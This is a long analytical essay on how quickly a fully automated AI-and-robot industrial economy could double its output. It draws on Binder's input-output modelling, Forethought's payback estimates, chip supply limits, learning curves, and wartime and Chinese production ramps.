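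Binder is probably right that AI able to do any remote job could soon do a large share of factory work, especially in factories designed for robots. His claim that hardware is not the bottleneck is less convincing. Existing machines may be capable enough, but there are far too few of them, and humanoids don't yet last through a shift. Getting from a capable AI to a large robot workforce could easily take several years.

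Production could grow a great deal even if robots couldn't do every task. Binder gives the example of an economy in which people still do one task in 20. If everyone moved to those remaining tasks, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. In practice the limit would come sooner, because many people would lack the skills or live in the wrong place.

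## How fast an automated industry could double

If robots could do all the work in mines, factories and power plants, growth would depend on how quickly the robots and facilities could produce more of themselves. Forethought's note on the industrial explosion estimates this speed in two ways. Both compare the cost of physical capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) with the value it produces in a year.

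### Two payback estimates

The first estimate treats the whole of US manufacturing as one big factory:

payback time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

Value added is what manufacturers earn from sales minus what they pay for materials and services. In 2022 they added about $2.6 trillion of value with about $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so the capital would take 2.1 years to pay for itself. (Forethought prints the formula upside down and both amounts in billions. Billions can't be right, since TSMC is spending $65 billion on three fabs in Arizona alone.)

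Capital could double in less than its payback time of 2.1 years. If manufacturers reinvested all the value they added, and new equipment began working immediately, capital would grow continuously at 48% a year (2.6/5.4) and double in 1.4 years. Doubling would take the full 2.1 years only if none of the new equipment began working until there was a complete second set.

Forethought raises the two-year estimate because it leaves out wages, which make up roughly half the cost of producing capital, and lowers it because automated factories could run day and night. AI might also manage the factories well enough to cut the time by a further factor of two to four. Together, these adjustments give a doubling time of about a year or less.

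The second estimate is for a humanoid robot:

payback time = cost of the robot ÷ value of its work per year

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would work three times as many hours and do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. A robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

A five-month doubling is too fast, because today's robot prices include only a small part of the cost of the factory. If a company spreads that cost over ten years but the number of robots doubles every year, it needs a new factory ten times as often as its prices assume. Factories also take a year or two to build, and a five-month doubling would require building them within weeks. Forethought therefore raises its estimate to one or two years, then lowers it to about a year because AI would replace expensive engineers and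 managers.

Forethought's summary table gives a doubling time of about a year for both methods, but the conclusion in the text is that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". Over ten years, an industry that doubles every year grows about 1,000-fold, while one that doubles every three years grows about tenfold.

Both methods also leave out much of what an expanding industry needs. The capital of US manufacturers doesn't include the mines and power plants that supply them, or the construction equipment used to build their factories. And many manufacturers make food, clothes and other consumer goods, which can't be used to build more factories.

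### The von Neumann growth rate

Input-output tables cover the whole supply chain by recording what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

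The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it, and Binder does so for an automated version of American industry in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts.

An economy with only two goods shows how the calculation works. It makes machines and small power plants, and needs both to make either.

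| To make each year | Machines in use | Power plants in use |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 0.5 | 1 |
| One power plant | 1 | 0.5 |

To make one machine and one power plant per year, the economy needs 1.5 of each. A year's output adds one to each stock of 1.5, so the economy grows at a rate of 1/1.5, or 0.67 a year, and doubles in 1.04 years (0.693/0.67).

This rate requires the right balance of goods. An economy with two machines but one power plant should at first make only power plants. It can make two a year, so after six months it has two of each and can grow at the full rate.

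If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, the growth rate falls from 0.67 to 0.57 per year and the doubling time rises to 1.2 years.

Delays slow it too. Suppose, ignoring wear, that all new equipment takes half a year to start working. The equipment that enters service today was made six months ago, when the economy was smaller. If r is the growth rate (a different r from the returns parameter), it has to satisfy

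r = 0.67 × e^(−0.5r)

The solution is about 0.52, which means a doubling time of 1.35 years. Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy. If every machine and power plant produced ten times as much, growth would be ten times as fast without the delay, but only about four times as fast with it.

### Results for American industry

Binder uses the US input-output tables for 2017, which divide the economy into 398 sectors. He adds government data on each sector's equipment, how quickly it wears out and how many hours plants run. In the first post, he assumes that AI and robots do all the work but still use 2017 production methods.

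Binder's central case assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. Because the robot works almost around the clock, it replaces about four full-time workers. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data center. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's (2020) estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. On that basis, one server could replace about 130 workers, or about $3,300 per worker.

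The table gives the doubling times that follow from Binder's growth rates. Each row adds to the one above. In an emergency, every plant would run day and night, as in a war, and stop only for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The last column is for plants that never stop.

| Included in the calculation | Current hours | Emergency hours | No stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
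| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The cost of robots and computing has little effect on doubling time because the economy needs far more of other things. They account for about 2% of output in the fastest-growing version. If both cost ten times as much, the emergency doubling time in the second row would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

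The delays average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because builders use materials gradually, a six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of construction. Growth would still be fast if construction took four years. The emergency doubling time would rise from just over a year to 1.4 years, before Binder accounts for costlier mining and energy.

The first four rows assume that the economy reinvests all its output. The last row uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consuming now against having more later, and they reinvest a little over half of output. Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

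Binder expects competition to push investment up. If two equal countries could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, then after two years the country that reinvested everything would produce more than twice as much as the other.

Even the 2.2-year doubling time is fast, equivalent to growth of about 38% a year. A report from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where Binder works, uses the term "explosive growth" for a world economy growing by 30% a year.

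### Starting from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right balance of industries, and today's economy is far from it. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing version. Construction would rise from 5% to 20%.

The first doubling is slow because the industries that matter most start small. Suppose they account for 5% of output and double every year while everything else stays the same. Total output then takes 4.4 years to double. The second doubling takes only 1.5 years, because by then these industries make up more than half of output.

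In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models this transition with 71 broader sectors. An imaginary planner decides what to build, and consumption never falls below today's level. The model begins when AI and robots can do all the work, and it assumes that plants run on emergency hours. Binder measures progress by energy output, since everything needs energy and it grows more slowly than the other essential industries.

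| Largest share of output saved | Delay for new equipment | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | Over 3.3 years |

Saving more than about 70% of output barely speeds up growth, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster. Taking apart existing buildings and equipment gains a few months at most, because much of that capital is housing, which is no use for making machines, and people still need most of the rest.

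Several of these assumptions are optimistic. The planner never builds the wrong factory, whereas real companies compete for the same machines and may put off expanding for fear of a glut, as turbine makers have done. Emergency hours, with every plant running day and night from the start, would require a large robot workforce that wouldn't exist yet. With no delays and no limit on saving, the first doubling takes 2.4 years on emergency hours but 4.3 years on current hours.

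Binder's robot numbers are roughly plausible. The number of robots in the model passes 20 million in about the fourth year. Denain and Rivière thought factories could be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year about three years after a surge in demand. The real economy might also start with more physical capital than the model does, because companies would probably have built many more chip factories, power plants and robots before full automation arrived.

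### Changing production methods

Current production methods suit an economy in which labour is expensive. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers what would change if it were cheap, still without any new technology:

- Companies wouldn't need offices, canteens, payroll departments or driver's cabs.
- AI could run average plants more like the best ones. The top tenth of plants in a typical manufacturing industry produce at least 50% more than the average from the same inputs, but Binder attributes only a third of the gap to things AI could fix.
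- Companies could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because by the end of its life the economy will be a billion times as large.
- Factories could replace some of their labour-saving equipment with robots. Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost about 8% of the wages they replaced.

Binder also looks at older production methods. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers but less machinery for each ton of steel than a modern one. With free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017. For 97 goods that have changed little enough to compare, such as electricity and aluminium, Binder's automated economy uses whichever method from five different years is best.

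| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods, with nothing for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| 2017 methods, with all four changes | 1.28–1.41 | About 6 months |
| Best methods from any year for the most comparable goods, with nothing for human workers | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Best methods from any year for all 97 goods, with the first three changes | 1.69–1.84 | About 5 months |

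All these rates assume emergency hours, full reinvestment and construction as fast as the fastest current projects. They don't account for mining becoming more expensive. Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

The nine-month figure is the best supported, because an automated factory clearly doesn't need offices. If people consumed a little under half of output, the doubling time would rise to about a year and a half. The faster figures depend on weaker evidence. Binder had Claude estimate how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be, and had no measurements to check the answers against. His estimate of how far companies would replace equipment with labour applies studies of small wage changes to a fall in wages of more than 90%.

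An engineer who commented on the post separately estimated that a machine shop with human staff could copy itself in about a year. The estimate fell to five weeks if the shop ran around the clock, used shorter-lived equipment and had everything in it shrunk to a fifth of the size, which speeds up many processes. Some, including ovens and electric motors, don't speed up, and tiny factories would eventually have to build full-sized ones. This makes the five-week estimate much less convincing than the one-year estimate.

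### Whether chips would hold everything back

A sector average can hide a bottleneck. The 2017 tables group the most advanced processors with much simpler chips, and the 71-sector version combines chips with other electronics. The tables also describe only American production. ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands, so the tables don't cover the inputs needed to make one. In Binder's model, the economy can produce more of these machines as easily as it produces other machinery.

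One reader raised this problem in the comments on the first post, arguing that doubling advanced chip production every year could be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by starting more production at once. He added that he hadn't studied chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

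How serious the problem is depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. If one server can do the work of 130 people, replacing 100 million workers would take about 770,000 servers. Binder assumes each server draws 12 kilowatts, so together they would draw about 9 gigawatts. The world's AI servers already draw about 20 gigawatts on average. If Binder's central case is right, there are already enough chips to begin the transition.

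But the plausible range for the computing needed to match a brain covers four orders of magnitude. If each worker needed ten times as much computing, the servers would draw 92 gigawatts. Using a quarter of their time, ASML's machines could support about 38 gigawatts of new AI hardware in 2028, so the chips would take more than two years to make at that rate. With 100 times as much computing per worker, the chips would take about 24 years. Binder accepts that a thousandfold higher computing cost could slow growth a lot, but he expects the cost to fall quickly.

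The number of chips would also have to keep up with the economy later on. ASML's plans might allow new computing power to grow 1.8-fold a year, which is nearly fast enough for an economy that doubles every year. At that rate, chips would slow the expansion somewhat but not stop it.

Other researchers are less optimistic about chip factories. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, expect a shortage of skilled people to limit AI computing over the next decade. Full automation would end that shortage but might come too late to prevent it. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that even a very capable AI would need trials with real wafers. Those trials would delay the first automated fabs more than later copies.

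### Tasks that resist automation

Binder assumes full automation, but some tasks might be too hard for AI or robots. Economists study this problem with weak-link models, in which the slowest tasks limit the whole process however fast the others become. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes production bottlenecks among nine arguments against explosive growth.

How far industry can grow before it runs short of workers depends on how much of the work people still do. If they did half of it, output could only double. In Binder's example, where people do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold.

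An economy that doubled every year would reach the 20-fold limit in just over four years. Binder thinks AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then. That isn't guaranteed, since they would be the hardest ones, but the incentive to automate them would be enormous. AI could also master them gradually. If it halved the remaining human share every year, the limit would double every year, and output could too.

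Economies have escaped bottlenecks before. *Explosive growth from substitution* discusses a study of British history by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), and attributes much of the Industrial Revolution's growth to a falling dependence on land. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell argues more generally that leaving a bottleneck out of a model can make its forecasts too slow as well as too fast. Removing one bottleneck may reveal another, but if one bottleneck has been holding many things back, removing it can help more than a simple model predicts.

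Only the tasks needed to make machines, buildings and energy matter here. People might always prefer human singers and babysitters, but robot factories don't need them. Binder accepts that human services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods, which economists call cost disease, but argues that this wouldn't stop physical output from growing.

Part of the disagreement with economists is therefore about what to measure. Suppose factories make ten times as many goods and their prices fall by 95%. People then spend half as much on goods as before. Most of their money goes to services that robots can't provide, so further gains in manufacturing add less and less to gross domestic product (GDP), which weights goods and services by their prices. Binder measures physical output and doesn't try to convert it to GDP. A weak-link model could correctly predict modest GDP growth while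 the number of factories doubled every two years. The number of factories matters more than GDP for energy, chips or weapons.

### Who would buy the output

Someone has to want all these goods. Another reader of Binder's first post asked who would buy a car every other day.

In the early years, most of the output would be machines and buildings for expanding companies. Binder suggests that prices of physical goods might even rise at first as investors competed for machinery. But companies invest because they expect to sell something eventually, so there would still need to be enough demand for their products later.

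Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is more than three doublings. People might then want things that are now too expensive for almost everyone, such as custom-built mansions.

However, the people with the greatest unmet needs have little money to spend, and automation could cut their wages further. For them to buy much more, prices would have to fall a long way or governments would have to redistribute some of the new wealth. Otherwise, companies might stop expanding well before output had grown tenfold.

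Governments in an arms race could also buy almost unlimited amounts of equipment, and AI companies would probably want more computing power for as long as it improved their systems. Weak consumer demand could therefore change what the economy built more than how fast it grew.

### From possible to likely

Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible, but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. This criticism is fair because the calculation assumes that AI and robots can do all the work, and input-output tables contain no evidence about whether or when they will.

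Binder partly agrees. He thinks economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. He says they may be right, but that this is a claim about technology rather than economics. That last point goes a little too far, because investment, demand and how fast companies adopt robots are economic questions.

He argues that a few years' delay in adoption matters little when nobody knows whether AI that can do any human job will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting when an industrial explosion might begin, but less helpful for predicting how fast it would go. If companies took ten years to adopt robots, growth during those years would be slower than the model implies.

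Optimism about how soon automation will arrive has led to some implausible forecasts. The default scenario of Epoch AI's GATE model projected that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027. The economists who discussed the model in *Techno prophets try macroeconomics* said this figure astonished them. Such growth looks very unlikely in 2027, when most humanoid robots still can't work a full shift.

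Binder describes his first growth rate as a conservative lower bound for anyone who expects AI to improve technology quickly. It is also an upper limit for an economy that keeps its 2017 methods, because he calculated the fastest growth those methods allow. Actual growth could be faster than this rate if technology improves, or slower because of poor investment, slow adoption and chip shortages.

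In the early years, the obstacles would probably matter more. If robots could do nearly all industrial work and governments allowed it, energy output might take five to ten years to double the first time, then two or three years for each of the next few doublings.

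## Learning curves and past production ramps

Binder's first growth rates assume that the thousandth robot factory takes as much work to build as the first, but manufacturers usually get better with practice. Unit cost tends to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. The American engineer Theodore Wright published it in 1936 after studying airplane factories. If a factory's 10th plane costs $100,000 and each doubling saves 20%, its 20th costs $80,000 and its 40th $64,000.

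### How learning speeds up growth

As a formula, Wright's law is

cost = starting cost × N^(−b)

where N is cumulative output, counted as 1 at the start, and b describes how quickly cost falls. Cost halves every 1/b doublings, so b is 1/3 if it takes three.

Suppose that machines build more machines, and that the cost of a machine is the machine time needed to build it. When the cost halves, the same machines can build twice as many new ones in a year, so the growth rate doubles. If every machine ever built stays in use, N is also the number of machines, and it grows at

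dN/dt = g × N^(1+b)

where g is the initial growth rate. Reaching N machines takes

t = (1 − N^(−b)) / (b × g)

If the machines would double once a year without learning, g is 0.693. With b at 1/3, learning cuts the time for a 512-fold expansion from nine years to 3.8.

| Machines compared with the start | No learning | Whole cost follows Wright's law | Half the cost follows Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
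| 8 times | 3 years | 2.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 64 times | 6 years | 3.2 years | 4.6 years |
| 512 times | 9 years | 3.8 years | 6.4 years |

In the middle column of times, the ninth doubling takes less than two months, and the number of machines becomes infinite after 4.3 years. Real factories take longer than two months to build, and Ord's proof rules out infinite growth in any loop with a fixed delay. In the last column, half the cost never falls, so the doubling time cannot drop below six months.

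Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. It extends this pattern over a billionfold expansion, from 100,000 humanoids to 100 trillion, and gets a final doubling time of a few hours in its median case. Forethought acknowledges that factories or other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and limit their growth.

### Why old industries learn slowly

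A young industry can double its cumulative output quickly because it hasn't made much yet. Steel, power and construction have more than a century of output behind them, so each further doubling takes far more production.

Suppose two industries each double their yearly output every year for three years. Each makes 2, then 4, then 8 times its original yearly output, for a total of 14 years' worth at the original rate. Assume b is 1/3 for both. If the first industry had previously made one year's worth, its cumulative output rises from 1 to 15, and its costs fall by 59%. If the second had made 30 years' worth, its cumulative output rises from 30 to 44, and its costs fall by only 12%.

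Industries whose costs fall slowly with production experience make up most of an expanding economy. Robots and computing are a small part of output in Binder's calculation, so making them cheaper would do little by itself to lower overall costs.

Construction may hardly become more efficient with experience. Brian Potter, who writes about industrial production, found that building 100 square feet of an American house takes slightly more hours than it did 50 years ago, according to Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Brian Potter*. Potter adds that modern houses are much better, so hours per square foot understate progress. Builders might also learn more easily from identical robot factories than from houses on different sites.

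### Measured learning rates

The usual evidence for Wright's law across industries is a 2013 comparison of dozens of technologies by Nagy and colleagues. The table gives Forethought's summary of their results and converts it into the cost saving per doubling of cumulative production.

| Industry | Doublings of output needed to halve cost | Saving per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
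| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |

With ten doublings per halving, the 512-fold expansion would take 6.7 years instead of 3.8. Forethought takes its figure of three doublings for the whole economy from Bloom and colleagues, who measured research effort rather than production. The figure is therefore a convenient middle value for b, but not a measured learning rate for machines.

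It is also hard to tell whether production causes the savings. Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law forecast costs best, closely followed by a version of Moore's law in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year (quoted in *Technological Parasitism*, 2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two methods usually made errors in the same direction. This is expected when output grows steadily, because experience then also rises steadily over time. If output suddenly expanded, the two laws' forecasts would diverge. If costs fall with time rather than output, building machines ten times as fast won't make them cheaper any sooner.

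Nobody has published a reliable learning curve for humanoid robots. Forethought cites an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that robot costs halve with every doubling of output, but notes that ARK doesn't provide its raw data. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in output would reduce the cost of a $100,000 humanoid to $1,000, which would hardly pay for its motors and gears. If it took three doublings to halve the cost, the same increase would reduce it to about $22,000. Current prices are not enough to determine the real rate, because the cheapest and most expensive humanoids are very different machines, and a company may sell its early robots below cost.

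Memory chips have a better record because manufacturers make huge numbers of nearly identical ones. Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied seven generations of the most common kind and found that costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of a company's output. Companies also learned from their competitors, including those in other countries. But experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of the seven cases. A chip company that changes its product every few years therefore has to relearn much of its manufacturing.

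### Why fabs keep getting more expensive

Wright's original study covered a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out. Chip companies, by contrast, build each new generation of fabs to print finer patterns, which takes more steps and costlier machines. YesPress' *The Engineer Who Asked Why*, a profile of Potter, puts the cost of a modern fab at $20 billion and an EUV machine at $400 million. Rock's law is an industry rule of thumb that the cost of a fab doubles about every four years, or rises about 19% a year.

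Transistors have still become cheaper, because each fab makes many more of them. According to the same profile, their cost has fallen 300-million-fold in 50 years, halving about every 21 months. If the computing power of each chip rises 1.4-fold a year while the cost of a fab of the same capacity rises 1.19-fold, computing power per dollar of fab rises by about 18% a year. Rising fab costs would then cancel more than half of the gain from better chips. Rock's law probably overstates how fast the cost of the same capacity rises, since newer fabs are often larger as well.

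Copying one fab design many times would avoid these rising costs and make Wright's law more likely to apply, though chips would improve less. The industry would also start with a lot of experience, and doubling even the number of fabs in VerWey's count would mean building another 635.

### Aircraft and ships in the Second World War

The American war effort in World War II is the largest test of how fast a country can expand production. The table shows how many military aircraft the government accepted from factories (*Aircraft and Equipment*, a statistical record of the Army Air Forces) and how many Liberty ships builders completed (mathscinotes, *Liberty Ship Production Data*, 2018). Liberty ships were simple cargo ships that many yards built to a standard design.

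| Year | Military aircraft | Liberty ships |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 0 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 2 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 542 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1,294 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 728 |
| 1945 (aircraft to August) | 45,377 | 144 |

The number of aircraft built annually doubled about once a year between 1940 and 1944. This understates the later growth because factories built fewer small trainers and 59% more heavy bombers in 1944 than in 1943. Brian Potter's *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (2024) reports that the total weight of aircraft built annually rose 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, doubling every ten months.

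Most of this growth came from adding workers and factories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944) puts employment at no more than 100,000 in January 1940 and about 2.1 million in late 1943, a rise of at least 21-fold. The weight of airframes produced per employee rose less than fivefold, from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 in May 1944. Potter reports that engine factory floor space grew from 1.7 million to 75 million square feet.

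Even this expansion fell short of its goals. President Roosevelt asked for 60,000 aircraft in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943, and industry delivered 79% and 68% of those numbers. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* says American industry as a whole reached about 60% of the targets set in February 1942, although shipbuilders met theirs.

Willow Run, a giant plant that Ford built in Michigan to make B-24 bombers, shows how slow production can be in a new factory's first year. Consolidated, which designed the B-24, was already making it in San Diego.

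| B-24s accepted | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated, San Diego | 169 | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 |
| Ford, Willow Run | 0 | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 |

Ford broke ground on its Willow Run plant in 1941 and tried to build bombers the way it built cars, with heavy tooling made for one exact design. The Army kept changing the design, and Ford struggled to find and keep enough workers so far from Detroit. The plant made only about 2% as many B-24s as the San Diego plant in 1942, but 63% more than San Diego in 1944. Ford's approach worked, but only about three years after construction began.

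The German record is similar. Scherner and Streb (2017) examined the audits of six companies and found that aircraft production grew continuously, without the sudden rise after 1941 that is usually credited to the armaments minister Albert Speer. The government had made the important changes before the war, including concentrating on a few types of aircraft.

### How much came from learning

Wartime aircraft and ship production became the textbook example of learning by doing, in which people get more productive by repeating the work. Wright ran American aircraft production and reportedly used his law to forecast costs. Later economists found that practice explained less of the productivity gains than it had seemed to.

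Calship, a large shipyard in California, needed far less labour per Liberty ship as the war went on. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) added records of shipbuilders' equipment and the quality of their ships to the analysis. Including equipment changed the estimated effect of learning, and part of the productivity gain was achieved by building lower-quality ships. An earlier version of the paper linked most of Calship's gain to added equipment and lower quality, measured by how likely a ship was to develop serious fractures.

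Added equipment matters a great deal for the acceleration formula. A shipyard that buys cranes to save labour produces more per worker, but it also has to pay for the cranes. In an economy where machines do all the work, adding equipment may just replace one kind of machine time with another. Learning curves measured in labour hours can therefore make b look higher than it would be for self-copying machines.

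*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) is the best attempt to separate the effect of practice from that of time. It uses monthly labour data for 152 product series, costs for more than 500 military products, and contract prices for ten broad categories. In peacetime, falling prices can raise sales, so producers gain experience partly because prices fell. But in wartime the military ordered what it needed for the fighting, and output rose quickly, levelled off and then fell.

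Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. This fits Wright's law, since cumulative output was still rising, but it could also reflect a general trend over time. Across all their data, Lafond and colleagues attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to such a trend, and the version published in 2022 reached the same result.

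If experience causes only half of the learning in the earlier example, b falls from 1/3 to 1/6, and the 512-fold expansion takes 5.6 years instead of 3.8. The general trend would shorten this somewhat, but higher output wouldn't speed up the trend. Practice may account for less than half of the learning, since Lafond and colleagues couldn't separate it from research and other improvements that grow with output. Their model also assumes labour and equipment grow together.

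Pressure to produce can also make factories improve. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024) uses monthly records from American aircraft plants in World War II. The government often gave orders to the plants it expected to do best, so Ilzetzki estimated the demand on each plant from how many aircraft of the same broad type all the other plants made. In the 2023 working paper version, 1% more demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent, after adjusting for how intensively the plant used its equipment. Productivity grew 60–100% more in plants that had been short of capacity at the start of the war.

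If that result holds for large changes, doubling demand would raise productivity by about 26%, so the plant would still need 59% more labour and equipment. The plants under most pressure replaced near-handmade methods with production lines, sent more work to other companies and reduced absenteeism. These changes partly copied what carmakers already did, so an industry that already uses the best methods has less to gain. Before the war, aircraft cost 30 to 40 times as much per pound as cars, according to New Savanna's *How the US manufactured 300K airplanes for WWII in five years* (2024), which quotes Potter.

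### Why productivity fell overall

Learning on individual products didn't make American manufacturing as a whole more productive during the Second World War. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) measures output against labour and capital combined. By that measure, productivity grew by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 3.7% a year until 1944, or about a tenth in total. In 1948 it was still lower than in 1941.

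In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) blames wartime drops in productivity on sudden changes in what factories made. Suppose a plant learns to make B-24s cheaply, then retools for the larger B-29. Costs fall during each production run, but the first B-29 is expensive, and much of the experience with the B-24 is no longer useful. Factories also lost time to shortages, and companies hoarded materials. The Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) quotes Field's account that productivity dropped in 1942, recovered somewhat in 1943 as factories learned, and fell again in 1944 when many products changed.

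The size of the fall depends on how one values weapons. B-29s cost about three times as much as B-24s on average. If each was worth three B-24s, the higher price reflected a better aircraft rather than lower productivity. Field can't directly tell whether it was, because no one sold bombers on an open market. Comparing 1941 with 1948 avoids most of this problem. Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, calls the case persuasive, though Field says the economist Bob Gordon remains sceptical.

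Field's results are compatible with Ilzetzki's, because one aircraft line can improve while the wider economy becomes less efficient. An industrial explosion would face the same difficulty, because many factories would have to switch to making machinery while AI kept producing better designs. Companies might do better to freeze a good robot design for a few years than to adopt every improvement.

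### Peacetime ramps

Two Chinese industries have recently grown almost as fast as wartime aircraft production did. The China Association of Automobile Manufacturers counted sales of 1.4 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles in 2020 and 12.9 million in 2024, so sales doubled about every 15 months. China's National Energy Administration reported 55 gigawatts of new solar power in 2021 and 278 in 2024, a similar pace.

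Both industries had subsidies, local governments eager to provide land and loans, and suppliers that were already making batteries, electronics or glass. When supply outruns demand, prices can fall faster than learning curves predict. Solar panel prices fell by almost half in 2023, although the world's total installed capacity grew by only about a third. If each doubling of capacity cuts prices by 20%, Wright's law predicts a fall of about 9%. Most of the remaining drop probably came from a glut, which forced manufacturers to sell at a loss.

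Tesla's Shanghai plant is the usual example of fast construction. Tesla held the ground-breaking ceremony in January 2019, and construction is commonly said to have taken 168 days. The first customers, all Tesla employees, received their cars at the end of December, and by 2022 the plant was making more than 700,000 cars a year.

Tesla made mistakes producing the Model 3 sedan in the United States before it began making the car in Shanghai. It had planned to make 5,000 a week by the end of 2017 but didn't reach that rate until mid-2018. The Shanghai plant started with a simpler version of the production line and at first imported many of the parts.

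Levitt, List and Syverson studied an American car plant where defects per car fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks, according to Chicago Booth. NBER's *Learning by Doing* (2012) estimates that, overall, defects halved with each tenfold rise in cumulative output. A second shift started after seven weeks, having watched the first for only a week, and didn't begin with a high defect rate. Much of the learning must have been in the equipment and procedures rather than in the skills of individual workers. Copied AI systems would also start with what had already been learned, though problems with local suppliers or new machines would still take time to fix.

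### What would carry over to AI

Guaranteed demand would help an AI-driven expansion as much as it helped aircraft makers. On most aircraft contracts, the US government paid the manufacturer's costs plus a fixed fee, and it financed many of the factories. Field calculates that by 1944, government-owned manufacturing capital was worth half as much as all privately owned manufacturing capital. Similar guarantees would reassure manufacturers who fear a glut, as turbine makers do now, but only a government could easily provide them for a whole economy.

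Governments could also give robot and chip factories priority for scarce materials. In March 1942 the War Production Board made speed of delivery its first criterion for placing contracts and dropped price from the list. Priority speeds up a favoured industry by leaving less for others. Aircraft procurement peaked at a tenth of pre-war GDP, according to Ilzetzki. Governments can't prioritise every industry at once, so a ten-month doubling time for aircraft doesn't show that a whole economy could double that fast.

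Some factories could switch to new products, as American car plants did in 1942 and could do again to make humanoid robots. Far fewer factories could switch to making chips, because only existing fabs have suitable cleanrooms and machines.

Idle workers gave the United States a smaller advantage over a future robot industry than the 1940 unemployment rate suggests. About one in seven American workers was unemployed when the expansion began. A robot industry would have to build its own workers, although office workers displaced by AI could help at first. But by the time the country entered the war in December 1941, it was close to full employment, according to Ilzetzki, and had made only one in 12 of its wartime aircraft. Most of the later workers came from civilian industries or had not previously had jobs.

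Machines were harder to find than people. Field notes that in December 1941 the United States rationed little except machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. Every arms factory needed them, and so did the companies that made them. Gear-cutting machines could limit robot production in the same way, and EUV machines could limit chip production.

Wartime products were also much simpler. A new worker could learn to rivet or weld in weeks, and a Liberty ship could still carry cargo if some of its welds were poor. A few badly placed atoms on a Zeiss mirror can spoil a chip pattern, so chipmakers can't trade quality for speed as shipbuilders did.

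Humanoid robot production is closer to wartime aircraft production. Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If output grew 64-fold in five years, as American aircraft production did by weight, it would reach about a million in 2030. Denain and Rivière's range of 1.5 to 3 million would require 94- to 188-fold growth. That is faster than aircraft production grew during the war, but from a much smaller start. Liberty ship production, which also started small, rose from 2 to 542 in a single year.

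## Raw materials, energy and physical limits

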